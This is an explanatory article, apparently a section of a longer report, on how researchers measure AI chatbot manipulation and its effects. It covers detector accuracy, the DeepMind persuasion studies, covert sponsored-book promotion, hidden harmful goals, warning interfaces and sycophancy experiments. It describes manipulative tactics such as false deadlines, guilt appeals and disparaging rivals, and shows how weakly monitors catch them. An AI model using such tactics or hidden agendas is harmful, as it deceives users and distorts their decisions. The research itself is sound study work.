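The builder also has to choose whether to count replies or conversations. Suppose two chatbots each give ten replies per conversation, and every reply from a given chatbot has the same independent chance of containing a cue. If 9 percent of the first chatbot's replies contain a cue, about 61 percent of its conversations contain at least one. If 30 percent of the second chatbot's replies contain a cue, about 97 percent of its conversations contain at least one. The second chatbot's rate is more than three times the first's when counted by reply, but only about 1.6 times when counted by conversation.

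Researchers check a detector by comparing its answers with human labels. Akbulut and colleagues first used clear examples that two to five outside experts had labelled. The detector was right 94.8 percent of the time. Of its flags, 92.8 percent were correct (precision), and it caught 93.8 percent of the real cues (recall).

Precision depends on how common the cue is. These three figures imply that about 39 percent of the examples contained the cue and that the judge wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the rest. If only 2 percent of responses contained the cue and the judge's error rates stayed the same, fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

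The judge did much worse on hard cases. For each cue, Akbulut and colleagues collected up to 100 responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and two lay people labelled each one. The updated judge agreed with these labels only 57 percent of the time, and people confirmed about 70 percent of its flags. Experts then labelled a small number of the same responses. Their agreement with the judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, and their agreement with the lay labellers had an alpha of −0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Akbulut and colleagues count this in the judge's favour because it agreed with the experts more than the lay labellers did. But 0.15 is still close to chance, so there is hardly any agreed answer for a detector to match on borderline responses.

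Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether the detector's scores rise when the chatbot is instructed to manipulate. They had the chatbot talk to simulated users, played by another language model. The detector found manipulative cues in 64.5 percent of responses when the instructions called for manipulation, 22.3 percent when they called only for persuasion, and 1.9 percent when they called for helping the user decide. The detector therefore raises few false alarms on plainly helpful advice, and it can distinguish these kinds of instruction on average, even if many of its individual verdicts are debatable.

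### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues then tested whether more manipulative cues meant more influence. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). About a third of participants read slanted flip cards. Another third talked to a model instructed to argue for an assigned side ("non-explicit steering"). The rest talked to a model that was also instructed to use manipulative cues ("explicit steering").

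In the policy studies, participants discussed proposals such as police use of live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they compared two invented supplements. Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a flipped belief if someone who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards crossed the midpoint. For everyone else, they counted a strengthened belief if the person moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale that the model or cards favoured.

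Each study also had two measures of behaviour. One was a commitment in principle, such as agreeing to sign a petition or to consult an adviser, and the other involved part of the participant's bonus. The table gives the share of people who showed each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

| Subject and outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
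| Policy: flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% |
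| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: spent bonus on a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The judge counted cues only in the policy studies, because the researchers had validated it on that subject. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. (Simulated users had drawn out more than twice as many, so testing only with simulated users may inflate the rate.) The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of responses with cues, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two chatbots.

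The comparison between explicit and non-explicit steering is the study's best evidence that more manipulation need not mean more influence, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. But the estimate is imprecise. The share of flipped beliefs was about 3.5 points higher under explicit steering, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 3 points lower to 10 points higher. The extra cues could therefore have added nothing, or a good deal relative to the roughly 14 points by which non-explicit steering beat the cards.

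In finance and health, explicit steering sometimes had more effect. Three of the twelve comparisons between the chatbots were significant: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. Explicit steering had the larger effect in all twelve, though some of the differences disappear in rounding and the same people are counted in several comparisons. Saying only that outcomes "often" did not differ can obscure this pattern.

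But the extra influence may not have come from the cues. In health, participants rated the explicitly steered chatbot's knowledge at 3.32 out of 5 and the other's at 2.78, and they also found it more helpful and less repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which made the conversation dull. The instruction to manipulate may have made it stick less closely to that information. In the policy studies, the two chatbots got nearly identical ratings for knowledge and were also about equally persuasive.

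Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, while maligning an out-group and inducing doubt correlated with more. They report in a footnote to the latest version of their paper that they have corrected these correlations, so press summaries based on the first version may be wrong. In the article that accompanied the first version, King wrote only that certain tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes and that this needs further research.

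The individual cues were not randomly assigned, so a chatbot may have used guilt when people were already resisting. Still, the pattern shows a problem with adding cues together. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common cues, and two of those three were associated with less belief change. A total that combines cues with opposite associations could easily have no relation to belief change, even if each cue had one.

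### Movement towards a goal

Moving towards the assigned goal does not necessarily mean making a worse decision. The health studies offered a choice between, for example, a sleep tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves 30 percent of users groggy the next morning, and one that takes over an hour but has few side effects. Either could be right, depending on how alert the person needs to be in the morning. Asking to speak to a financial adviser also counted as a success for the chatbot, although a cautious investor might do that after talking to a chatbot.

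The bonus investment is an even clearer case. After choosing a strategy, British and American participants could keep an extra pound or dollar or invest it in that strategy. The invested money would double if the strategy gained more than 5 percent, halve if it lost more than 5 percent, and otherwise be returned in full. The stable fund was described as one that might gain around 8 percent in a good year and lose around 2 percent in a bad one. On those figures, someone who had put everything into the stable fund would double the dollar in a good year and get it back in a bad one, so they could never do better by keeping it.

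The risky fund might gain or lose 25 percent or more, and a dollar invested in it would return either $2 or 50 cents. If good and bad years were equally likely, the average return would be $1.25. A cautious person could still refuse, and the descriptions listed only possible outcomes. But given the information participants had, most people who wanted more money should probably have invested. The chatbots raised the share who did so from 52 percent to 60 and 62 percent. Akbulut and colleagues count this increase as manipulative efficacy, but it may well have been an improvement.

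In the policy studies, the petition and the charity always matched the participant's final view, so signing was consistent with what people believed by then. But the study had no benchmark for whether they were right to believe it.

### Subjects and countries

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and that its success in one subject doesn't predict its success in another. These rankings compare the chatbots with the flip cards, which were more persuasive in some subjects than in others. Among people whose beliefs could have been strengthened, the cards did so for 17 percent in finance and 58 percent in health. The health cards looked like reviews from ordinary users ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), which people may find more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

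Without the comparison with the cards, the order for strengthened beliefs reverses. Explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 59 percent of people in health, 56 percent in policy and 49 percent in finance. These raw rates are no better as a measure of the model's influence, because some people's beliefs would have strengthened anyway. But the reversal shows that a claim such as "AI is least manipulative about health" depends partly on how much the cards changed people's beliefs.

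Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or their money although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs, which is another sign that belief change does not reliably predict action.

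But these comparisons pooled people who had talked to a chatbot with people who had read cards. If Indian participants were more willing to donate in both groups, the totals would differ between countries even if the chatbot had the same effect everywhere. The policies also differed by country, for example farm subsidies in India and public broadcasting in the US. The results are a good reason to test a model in each place where people will use it, but they don't establish that AI manipulation works better in one country than in another.

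### Predicting the size of the change

Akbulut and colleagues used one detector, and others might do better. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested several existing detectors on a single set of conversations. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who each chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as encouraging risky investments, some had a prosocial one, and some had none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

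Participants whose chatbot had a hidden harmful goal had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using the prompts from earlier detectors, and compared the scores with how far each person's rating had moved in either direction.

| What the detector scores | Correlation with size of belief change |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
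| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness, authenticity and fairness (average) | −0.021 |
| Lying by an AI agent | 0.007 |
| Manipulation, as defined for courtroom transcripts | 0.039 |
| Manipulation, as defined for film dialogue | −0.022 |

Only the first correlation is statistically significant, and it explains about 2 percent of the variation. The score behind it is the only one in the table that rates how persuasive the whole conversation was, rather than something wrong with it. Shen and colleagues conclude that such detectors are "linguistic classifiers" and not "behavioral predictors", but add that detecting deceptive language is still worth doing.

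Some of the detectors were prompts written for other settings, such as films or courtrooms. They may be poor at spotting manipulation in advice about savings, and if so, their failure to predict belief change is weak evidence about whether manipulation itself matters. The outcome measure also ignored the direction of belief change, so a person who moved 20 points away from the chatbot's position counted the same as one who moved 20 points toward it.

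The researchers next asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, far better than any detector. The typical error, weighted toward large misses, was 20 to 22 points.

For comparison, always guessing the average change, without looking at the conversations, would give a typical error of about 22 points, because the changes had a standard deviation of about 22. GPT-4o, the best of the four, had a typical error of 20. It therefore distinguishes to some extent between users who changed more and those who changed less, but its estimate for any one user is not much better than guessing the average.

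It is also not entirely fair to compare 0.46 with 0.137. The models predicted the direction of the change as well as its size, and they were given each person's starting rating. Someone who starts at 95 has much less room to go up than someone who starts at 10, so the first rating alone would predict some of the change. It would help to know how well a formula that used only that rating would have done. The models could also use the user's own messages. A message like "OK, you've convinced me" is strong evidence that the user's rating changed, but a detector that looks for the chatbot's tactics would miss it.

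Giving the models each participant's age, income, personality scores and moral values helped surprisingly little. Only one model improved much, from 0.38 to 0.42, and GPT-4o did slightly worse. GPT-4o's predictions of how far people would move were 1 to 2 points too low on average, while those of Meta's Llama 3.1 were 2 to 3 points too high.

### Why the scores predict so little

One possible explanation is noise in both the answers and the labels. People don't give exactly the same answer twice on a 100-point scale, even if nothing has happened in between, and no detector can predict that variation. Two trained annotators named the tactic in 98 of the replies that Shen and colleagues had collected, and they agreed on only 55 percent of them.

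This kind of noise can hide a real relationship. Suppose the true correlation between manipulation and belief change were 0.3, but half of the variation in each measurement was error. The observed correlation would be 0.3 × √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.15, which is about the correlation for the best score. Noise is a less plausible explanation for the other scores. With 1,035 people, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.039 extends only to about 0.10. Even if noise had halved the correlation, the true figure would be no more than about 0.2.

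Another explanation is that effective steering often contains no cue. A chatbot can choose which true facts to mention, or spend three paragraphs on one option and a sentence on the other. Under non-explicit steering, more than nine in ten policy responses contained none of the eight cues, yet the chatbot flipped 46 percent of opposing beliefs, compared with 31 percent for the cards. The index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues may be another example, since their chatbot moved many investors to the fund that was worse for them, and most of its conversations discussed the funds' fees. Adding more cues to a detector would not necessarily help, because only someone who knows which facts are missing can see that a selection is one-sided.

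Manipulative cues may also put people off. Policy participants rated the explicitly steered chatbot slightly less balanced than the other chatbot (3.50 against 3.70 out of 5) and slightly less concerned with helping them decide well. The differences are small, but participants who noticed the pressure may have discounted the chatbot's arguments. This would fit the finding that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. If people do discount such arguments, the manipulation that is easiest to detect would sometimes be the least dangerous, because users can detect it too.

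These explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes. The second has the most support, because chatbots can clearly influence people without using the listed cues. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a conversation had no influence, even if the detector is good at finding those cues. It is less clear whether a high score is evidence of extra influence. The policy results suggest that it is weak evidence at best, but their intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect.

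### Showing people the tactics

A label that doesn't predict influence might still help people resist it. DISARM, the live-warning interface that Smith and colleagues tested, cut the average movement towards a manipulative chatbot's goal by 78 percent. After the third reply, a notice warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click to see the manipulative phrase, the specific tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

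The tags, however, came from the chatbot's own plans, not from a detector. Before writing each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and which hidden goal to use, if any, and the interface showed the plan to the user. The researchers had first tried using a language model as a detector that read only the text. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, so they abandoned the detector. A company that monitors somebody else's chatbot will not have access to its plans, and tags from a detector like this one would be almost random.

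Even so, warnings from a poor detector might work. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and running summary together, so they can't tell which of them protected people. Perhaps hearing that the chatbot may have a hidden agenda is enough, and the tags add little. Testing the notice without tags, or with tags on the wrong replies, would show whether this is true. People also rated their own beliefs, so some of the reduction may reflect reluctance to admit that they had followed a chatbot just labelled manipulative.

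Every chatbot in the experiment had a harmful goal, so resisting it was always the right response. In ordinary use, a detector would also flag some honest advice. The tags might make users reject that advice just as readily, and the experiment can't show how often they would. An obvious next step would be to give half of the participants an honest chatbot with a few mistaken tags.

The warnings affected what people thought of the chatbot more than what they planned to do. Trust in its good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. The difference in people's intention to act on its advice was 0.52 standard deviations. People who know that an adviser is manipulative may still think, sometimes correctly, that some of its advice is useful.

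Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from people who saw the warnings. People carried on with no sign of resistance in 40.5 percent of the messages, disputed the content of the advice in 28.4 percent, and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 percent. Those who carried on without resistance more often also moved further towards the chatbot's goal, with a correlation of 0.28. That is about twice the highest correlation any existing detector achieved in Shen and colleagues' study, although the experiments differ too much for a strict comparison.

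This doesn't show that arguing protects people, since those who were already hard to persuade may have argued more. The cause doesn't matter for prediction, though. Reading the user's messages may be a better way to find conversations in which someone's beliefs are shifting than searching the chatbot's messages for tactics.

### When the tactic itself is the wrong

The weak link between manipulative cues and outcomes matters little to someone who objects to manipulation as a process harm, whatever its effects. For them, the important finding of the policy studies is that a model used manipulative cues in 8.8 percent of its responses without being instructed to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend measuring process and outcome separately, and don't treat the weak link as a reason to stop counting cues.

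This is a good answer, but a score used as evidence of wrongdoing has to be right about the reply in question, whereas one used only to predict belief change needs only to be useful on average. Detectors are most reliable in clear cases. In borderline cases, even the experts' labels hardly matched anyone else's, so an accusation based on a borderline flag would rest on a dispute over how to read a sentence.

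For some cues, company records are a better test than human labels. A detector could pick out sentences that mention deadlines or promises, and an auditor could check the company's files to see whether a fund's offer really closes at midnight or whether a chatbot can deliver the refund it promised. The auditor would not need to know whether any customer had believed these claims.

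## How to isolate the effect of one feature of a conversation

Google DeepMind's researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but did not assign what the chatbots said, so their correlations between cues and belief change are hard to interpret. Because a chatbot responds to the user, the user's attitude can influence both the tactics the chatbot uses and the user's decision.

### When the model picks the tactic

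In an invented example, a chatbot tries to get 200 people to switch funds, and sometimes uses a false deadline. Half of the people are receptive and half are resistant. The deadline raises the chance of switching by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 50 to 60 percent among receptive people and from 10 to 20 percent among resistant ones. But the chatbot uses the deadline mostly on people who argue, so 80 resistant people hear it and only 20 receptive people do.

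| | With the deadline | Without the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 12 of 20 switch | 40 of 80 switch |
| Resistant | 16 of 80 switch | 2 of 20 switch |
| Everyone | 28 of 100 switch | 42 of 100 switch |

A researcher who looks only at the bottom row will conclude that the deadline lowers switching by 14 points, although it makes everybody more likely to switch. If the chatbot had instead used the deadline on 80 receptive people and 20 resistant ones, the totals would be 52 percent with the deadline and 18 percent without it, and the deadline would seem more than three times as powerful as it is. Recruiting more people does not remove the error, because receptiveness is a confounder, meaning that it affects both whether the chatbot uses the deadline and whether the person switches.

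Comparing receptive people only with each other, and resistant people only with each other, gives the correct 10 points, but researchers have to know who is receptive. Suppose they ask a question beforehand and use the answers to classify 80 percent of each group correctly. Among people who gave the same answer, the deadline still seems to lower switching by about 8 points. With 90 percent classified correctly, it seems to lower switching by about 1 point, and with 95 percent it seems to raise it by less than 4 points. Researchers also can't learn from a survey beforehand that a user became annoyed in the fourth exchange, just before the chatbot brought up the deadline.

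### Mediation analysis

Researchers who want to know why a treatment worked often use mediation analysis, which divides its effect into a part that passes through a measured feature and a remainder. Let T be the instruction that researchers assign to the chatbot, M the amount of the feature in the conversation, and Y the user's choice. The usual method fits two equations:

M = constant + aT + error

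Y = constant + τ′T + βM + error

Here a is how much the instruction changes the feature, and β is how much the outcome differs with the feature among people whose chatbots had the same instruction. The indirect effect is aβ, and the direct effect is τ′, which covers everything else the instruction does. The total effect is τ′ + aβ. If an instruction raises the share of conversations with a false deadline by 40 percentage points, and a false deadline raises the switching rate by 10 percentage points, the indirect effect is 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points.

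Because researchers assign the instruction at random, they can trust their estimate of a. Their estimate of β could be biased, since they did not assign the feature. If the pattern in the invented example held under each instruction, they would estimate β as −14 points and the indirect effect as −5.6, when the true indirect effect is +4.

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) sets out an assumption, called sequential ignorability, under which the method works. The demanding part is that, among people with the same assignment and the same measured characteristics, nothing unmeasured influences both the feature and the outcome. The data can't confirm this, and Imai and colleagues accept that the assumption may often be too strong. They propose a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured common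 cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Readers can then judge whether a cause that strong is likely.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points out two further problems. A measured feature gets credit for the effects of any omitted features that tend to accompany it. The supposed outcome may also have caused the feature, as when a user's interest in a product leads the chatbot to tailor its praise to her. According to *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, statisticians have made such criticisms for decades, yet nearly every issue of the leading journals in social and personality psychology includes an analysis of this kind.

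### Strategies in the bookshop

Salvi and colleagues used mediation analysis to study how their chatbots sold sponsored books and to explain why readers chose these books 20.5 points less often when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent. They listed six strategies for promoting a book and five for disparaging one, and had three language models label every book description. They counted a strategy as present only if all three models agreed.

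For each conversation, the researchers calculated the difference between how often the chatbot used each strategy on sponsored books and how often it used it on rival books. If it hedged when describing three quarters of the rival books and none of the sponsored ones, the difference for hedging was 75 percentage points. The analysis covered the 1,207 conversations in which the chatbot was trying to persuade, including those with "Sponsored" labels. Three strategies had a statistically significant association with choosing a sponsored book.

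| Strategy | Difference in use, open persuasion | Difference in use, concealed persuasion | Association with choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging: caveats and warnings about rival books | 55 points | 38 points | +20.9 points |
| Understated description: flat, minimal accounts of rival books | 42 points | 8 points | +18.9 points |
| Personalisation: tying the sponsored book to the reader's tastes | 65 points | 33 points | +11.8 points |

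The last column gives the association with moving from equal treatment to the most unequal treatment possible, such as hedging about every rival and no sponsored book, rather than with adding a single caveat. The indirect effect of concealment through each strategy is the change in the strategy's use multiplied by this association. For hedging, that is 0.17 × 20.9, or about 3.6 points. The effect is about 6.4 points for understated descriptions and 3.8 for personalisation. With the other eight strategies included, the analysis attributes 11.8 of the 20.5 points lost through concealment to changes in strategy.

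Salvi and colleagues warn that the associations are not causal effects, because the model chose its strategies in response to each conversation. Something about a conversation may have both led the model to hedge more and made the reader easier to persuade.

How well the sponsored book suited the reader could have affected both the chatbot's hedging and the reader's choice. Because sponsorship was random, the sponsored book was sometimes the best of the five matches. The chatbot could then honestly say that the other four fitted the request less well, and the reader had good reason to choose the sponsored book anyway. The coding rules classed it as hedging when the chatbot said that a book took a different angle from the one requested. Hedging and sponsored choices could therefore rise together even if hedging persuaded nobody. Researchers could check part of this by adjusting for how closely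 each book matched the request, which the search software had to calculate to rank the books. The comparison could also understate the effect of hedging, if the chatbot hedged most with readers who were reluctant to take its advice.

In their discussion, Salvi and colleagues write less cautiously that the models persuade more by playing down the alternatives than by talking up the sponsored products. But the 95 percent intervals for hedging (10.9 to 31.0 points) and personalisation (3.8 to 19.8) overlap widely. Enthusiastic praise showed no significant association, but the chatbot gave it to nearly all sponsored books and hardly any others, a difference of 96 points. Almost every conversation included this praise, so the data can't show what readers would have done without it.

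The analysis also depends on which features researchers include. When Salvi and colleagues reran it using only measures of language, such as word count and how confident the text sounded, about three quarters of the loss from concealment seemed to pass through them. The strategies had accounted for 57 percent of the same loss. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so the language measures and the strategies can't be separate causes. They overlap, because a flat description of a book is also short.

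When the analysis included both strategies and language measures, the figure for hedging fell from 20.9 to 14.2 points. No feature remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though several came close. Together, the measures accounted for over 90 percent of the loss from concealment. But the interval for the unexplained part runs from about 13 points lower to 10 points higher, so much of the loss may have come from something else.

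### Text as a treatment

If researchers write all the texts in advance and assign them at random, instead of letting the model choose, the reader's attitude can no longer affect which text she sees. But texts with a false deadline may also be longer, ruder or more confident than those without one, and any of these differences could change what she does.

Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, analyse this problem. They use the word codebook for a rule that turns a text into a label, such as "contains a false deadline" or "does not". Write Z for the label, which is 1 or 0, and B for every other feature of the text that affects readers. The effect of interest is the difference that Z makes when B stays the same, averaged over the values of B:

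Effect = Σ [average Y when Z = 1 and B = b − average Y when Z = 0 and B = b] × Pr(B = b)

The sum runs over every value b that the other features can take. Simply comparing readers of texts with and without the deadline gives this effect if the other features are unrelated to the deadline or don't influence the outcome. Randomly assigning texts to readers doesn't guarantee that either condition holds.

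Fong and Grimmer use invented figures for election adverts to show how a second feature can distort the estimated effect of the first. In their example, negativity lowers turnout by 8 points on average, but negative adverts also differ from other adverts in how often they discuss policy, which affects turnout too. Simply comparing turnout among voters who got negative adverts with turnout among those who got other adverts therefore shows a drop of 10.7 points, even though every voter got an advert at random.

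Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles that used text as a treatment, published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. By their figures, 29 had designs in which another feature could have changed along with the one of interest. In one of them, a message appealing to voters' ethnic identity urged them to vote, while the comparison message urged people to recycle. Any difference in turnout could come from the ethnic appeal or from the reminder that there was an election.

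Researchers can measure other features of a text and adjust for them. Fong and Grimmer note that, unlike in most research of this kind, every such feature is in the text, so researchers can go back and measure one they overlooked. This helps less with live conversations, because the user's mood and prior opinions also affect what the chatbot writes, and the user may not have stated them.

Adjusting for every other feature would also be a mistake. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that are consequences of the one under study. A false deadline works partly by making a message sound urgent, so comparing only messages that sound equally urgent would remove some of the effect that researchers want to measure. Length raises the same problem in the bookshop, because understating a rival book largely means writing very little about it.

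Some researchers use software to turn each text into a long list of numbers that represents its content, and then adjust for those numbers. This method needs overlap, meaning that each set of numbers must be possible both with and without the feature being studied. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) examines how overlap fails when the numbers also record the feature itself. For example, if they record whether a text contains a false deadline, no text with one has the same numbers as a text without one, so researchers have no matching texts to compare.

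The way researchers write the codebook can also bias the results. They usually read some transcripts before deciding what to count. If they notice that people who switched funds had often received compliments, they may define "flattery" to fit those conversations and then find that flattery predicts switching. In *How to make causal inferences using texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) recommend dividing the data at random. Researchers develop the codebook on one part, then leave it unchanged and use the other part once to estimate effects. With an even split, the standard error is about 40 percent larger than with all the data. Splitting also does not remove confounding, so researchers still need a better experiment to estimate the effect of a strategy that the model chose, even if the strategy is well defined.

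### Assigning the feature

The simplest improvement is to assign instructions at random, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their strategies for getting petition signatures. This measures the effect of giving a chatbot a certain instruction, which is often what a developer or regulator needs to know, but it rarely isolates one feature. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to conceal its intent, personalisation and hedging fell, and the extra length of the sponsored descriptions dropped from 67 words to 29. The 20.5-point loss is the effect of the instruction, and random assignment can't show how much each of these changes contributed.

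If an instruction changed only one feature, researchers could calculate that feature's effect even when the chatbot didn't always comply. Suppose an instruction to invent deadlines raises the share of conversations with a false deadline from 10 to 40 percent, and raises switching by 3 percentage points. If nothing else changed, the false deadlines caused the whole increase, so their average effect in the additional conversations was 3 / 0.3 = 10 percentage points. But the instruction will probably make the chatbot pushier in other ways too, and the calculation would attribute the effects of that pushiness to the deadlines.

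Researchers can better isolate the effect of one feature, such as a deadline, by writing two versions of the same reply, one with the deadline and one without, and randomly assigning people to read one of them. Deleting the deadline also shortens the reply, so they might replace it with a neutral sentence of the same length. Even a perfectly matched pair shows only the deadline's effect in that particular reply. A deadline may be persuasive after a careful comparison of fees but not after a paragraph full of exclamation marks.

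Fong and Grimmer therefore recommend using many versions of each text. They tested whether learning about US commitments to Hong Kong makes Americans more willing to help protesters there. They wrote 100 versions of a passage about these commitments and combined them with varying selections from six other arguments, which made 555,660 possible texts. Each participant read one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the passage raised support by 5.2 points among 1,983 people, and by 2.7 points among 2,072 people when they repeated the experiment.

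Because the texts varied, the researchers could answer an objection afterwards. Texts about the commitment mentioned dates from the 1980s and 1990s more often than other texts did, and old dates might themselves affect readers. Some texts about the commitment had no dates, so the researchers could adjust for dates without running a new experiment. The adjustment barely changed the estimates, which became 4.7 and 2.5 points. A language model can now easily write hundreds of versions, though somebody still has to check that they differ as intended.

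Prepared replies can't respond to what a user says, so they miss much of what makes a chatbot persuasive. An experiment can keep the conversation live and remove cues at random. The chatbot writes its reply as usual, and a detector checks it for a cue, such as a false deadline, before the user sees it. If the detector finds one, software keeps or removes it with equal probability. Up to that point, the users and conversations in the two groups differ only by chance.

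In the invented example, the chatbot would use the deadline on 20 receptive and 80 resistant people. Of these people, 28 percent would switch if the deadline stayed in and 18 percent would if the software removed it. The comparison therefore gives the correct effect of 10 percentage points, without anyone having to know who was receptive. The method also has an ethical advantage when the chatbot is already in use, because researchers remove manipulation and never add it.

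If half of the detector's flags are wrong, and deleting a harmless sentence has no effect, the measured effect falls to 5 points. The estimate applies only to moments when this chatbot would have used a deadline, not to people on whom it would not have tried one. The model must also receive the edited reply as its own previous message, or it may later remind the user of a deadline she never saw. After the first coin flip, the conversations diverge. If the chatbot responds to a missing deadline by appealing to guilt two turns later, the comparison measures the effect of the deadline minus the effect of the guilt appeal. That difference is the right figure for judging a filter, but it understates the deadline's own effect.

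Researchers can also vary several features at once in a factorial design. With two features, each present or absent, there are four versions, and every participant counts towards the estimate for both features. The design can show whether one feature changes the effect of the other, which is called an interaction. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Each added feature doubles the number of versions, so the eight cues that DeepMind's detector looked for would make 256 versions.

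### Sycophancy as an assigned treatment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used several of these designs to study what happens when an AI takes the user's side in a quarrel. (An earlier version, posted in October 2025, had two of the three experiments.) They first measured propensity by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed what the poster had done in 51 percent of cases.

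In two experiments with 1,605 people, each participant imagined being in one of four such quarrels, then read a randomly assigned reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight turns, with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised them. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

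| Experiment | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrels, varying the tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrels, varying the supposed author | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation. Cheng and colleagues assigned who received affirmation, so these differences can't be due to the model affirming people who were already stubborn.

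The two experiments with imagined quarrels were factorial, so each varied both sycophancy and one other feature. In one, the reply was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In the other, participants were told it came from either a person or an AI. Neither tone nor supposed author significantly changed how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how much sycophancy affected these ratings. People trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but sycophancy influenced them about as much as when they thought a person had.

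These null results are less certain than the main effects. Cheng and colleagues report only one significant interaction between tone and sycophancy, which was on trust in the adviser's integrity. It was −0.57 points, with an interval from −1.14 to 0, so an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect an interaction of half a point.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from flattery, because the comparison replies disapproved of the user. Affirmation may have made people less willing to apologise, criticism may have made them more willing, or both may have happened. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. A group that received no reply would avoid this problem. Without one, the experiments can't show that sycophantic advice is worse than no advice, though they show that it leads to fewer apologies than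 criticism does.

The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work this way, by narrowing people's attention to themselves. But the researchers didn't vary this feature separately, so it could have caused the effect or merely accompanied the praise. Another factorial experiment could test this by independently varying whether the reply sides with the user and whether it describes how the other person probably feels. If describing those feelings restored people's willingness to apologise even when the reply sided with them, developers could reduce the damage without making chatbots more critical.

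Lower willingness to apologise can be called damage only if there is a benchmark for what people should have decided. For the imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues could use the forum's verdict that the user was in the wrong, so an apology was probably due. No forum had judged the real conflicts, and some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

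## From a paid experiment to ordinary use

The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments talked to a chatbot about a quarrel because researchers had asked them to. The same is true of nearly every chatbot effect described so far. Such experiments measure what a conversation does once it takes place. The effect on decisions in ordinary life also depends on how many people have such a conversation, and on how much of its effect is left when they decide:

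average effect = share of people who have the conversation × effect right after it × share of the effect that remains

If a conversation moves opinions by 10 points, one user in twenty has that conversation, and 40 percent of the effect remains when users make their decision, the average user's opinion moves by 10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that exposure to digital content generally varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. If that holds for chatbots, a company could gain more influence by reaching ten times as many people than by making its model somewhat more persuasive.

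### Eight weeks of covert argument

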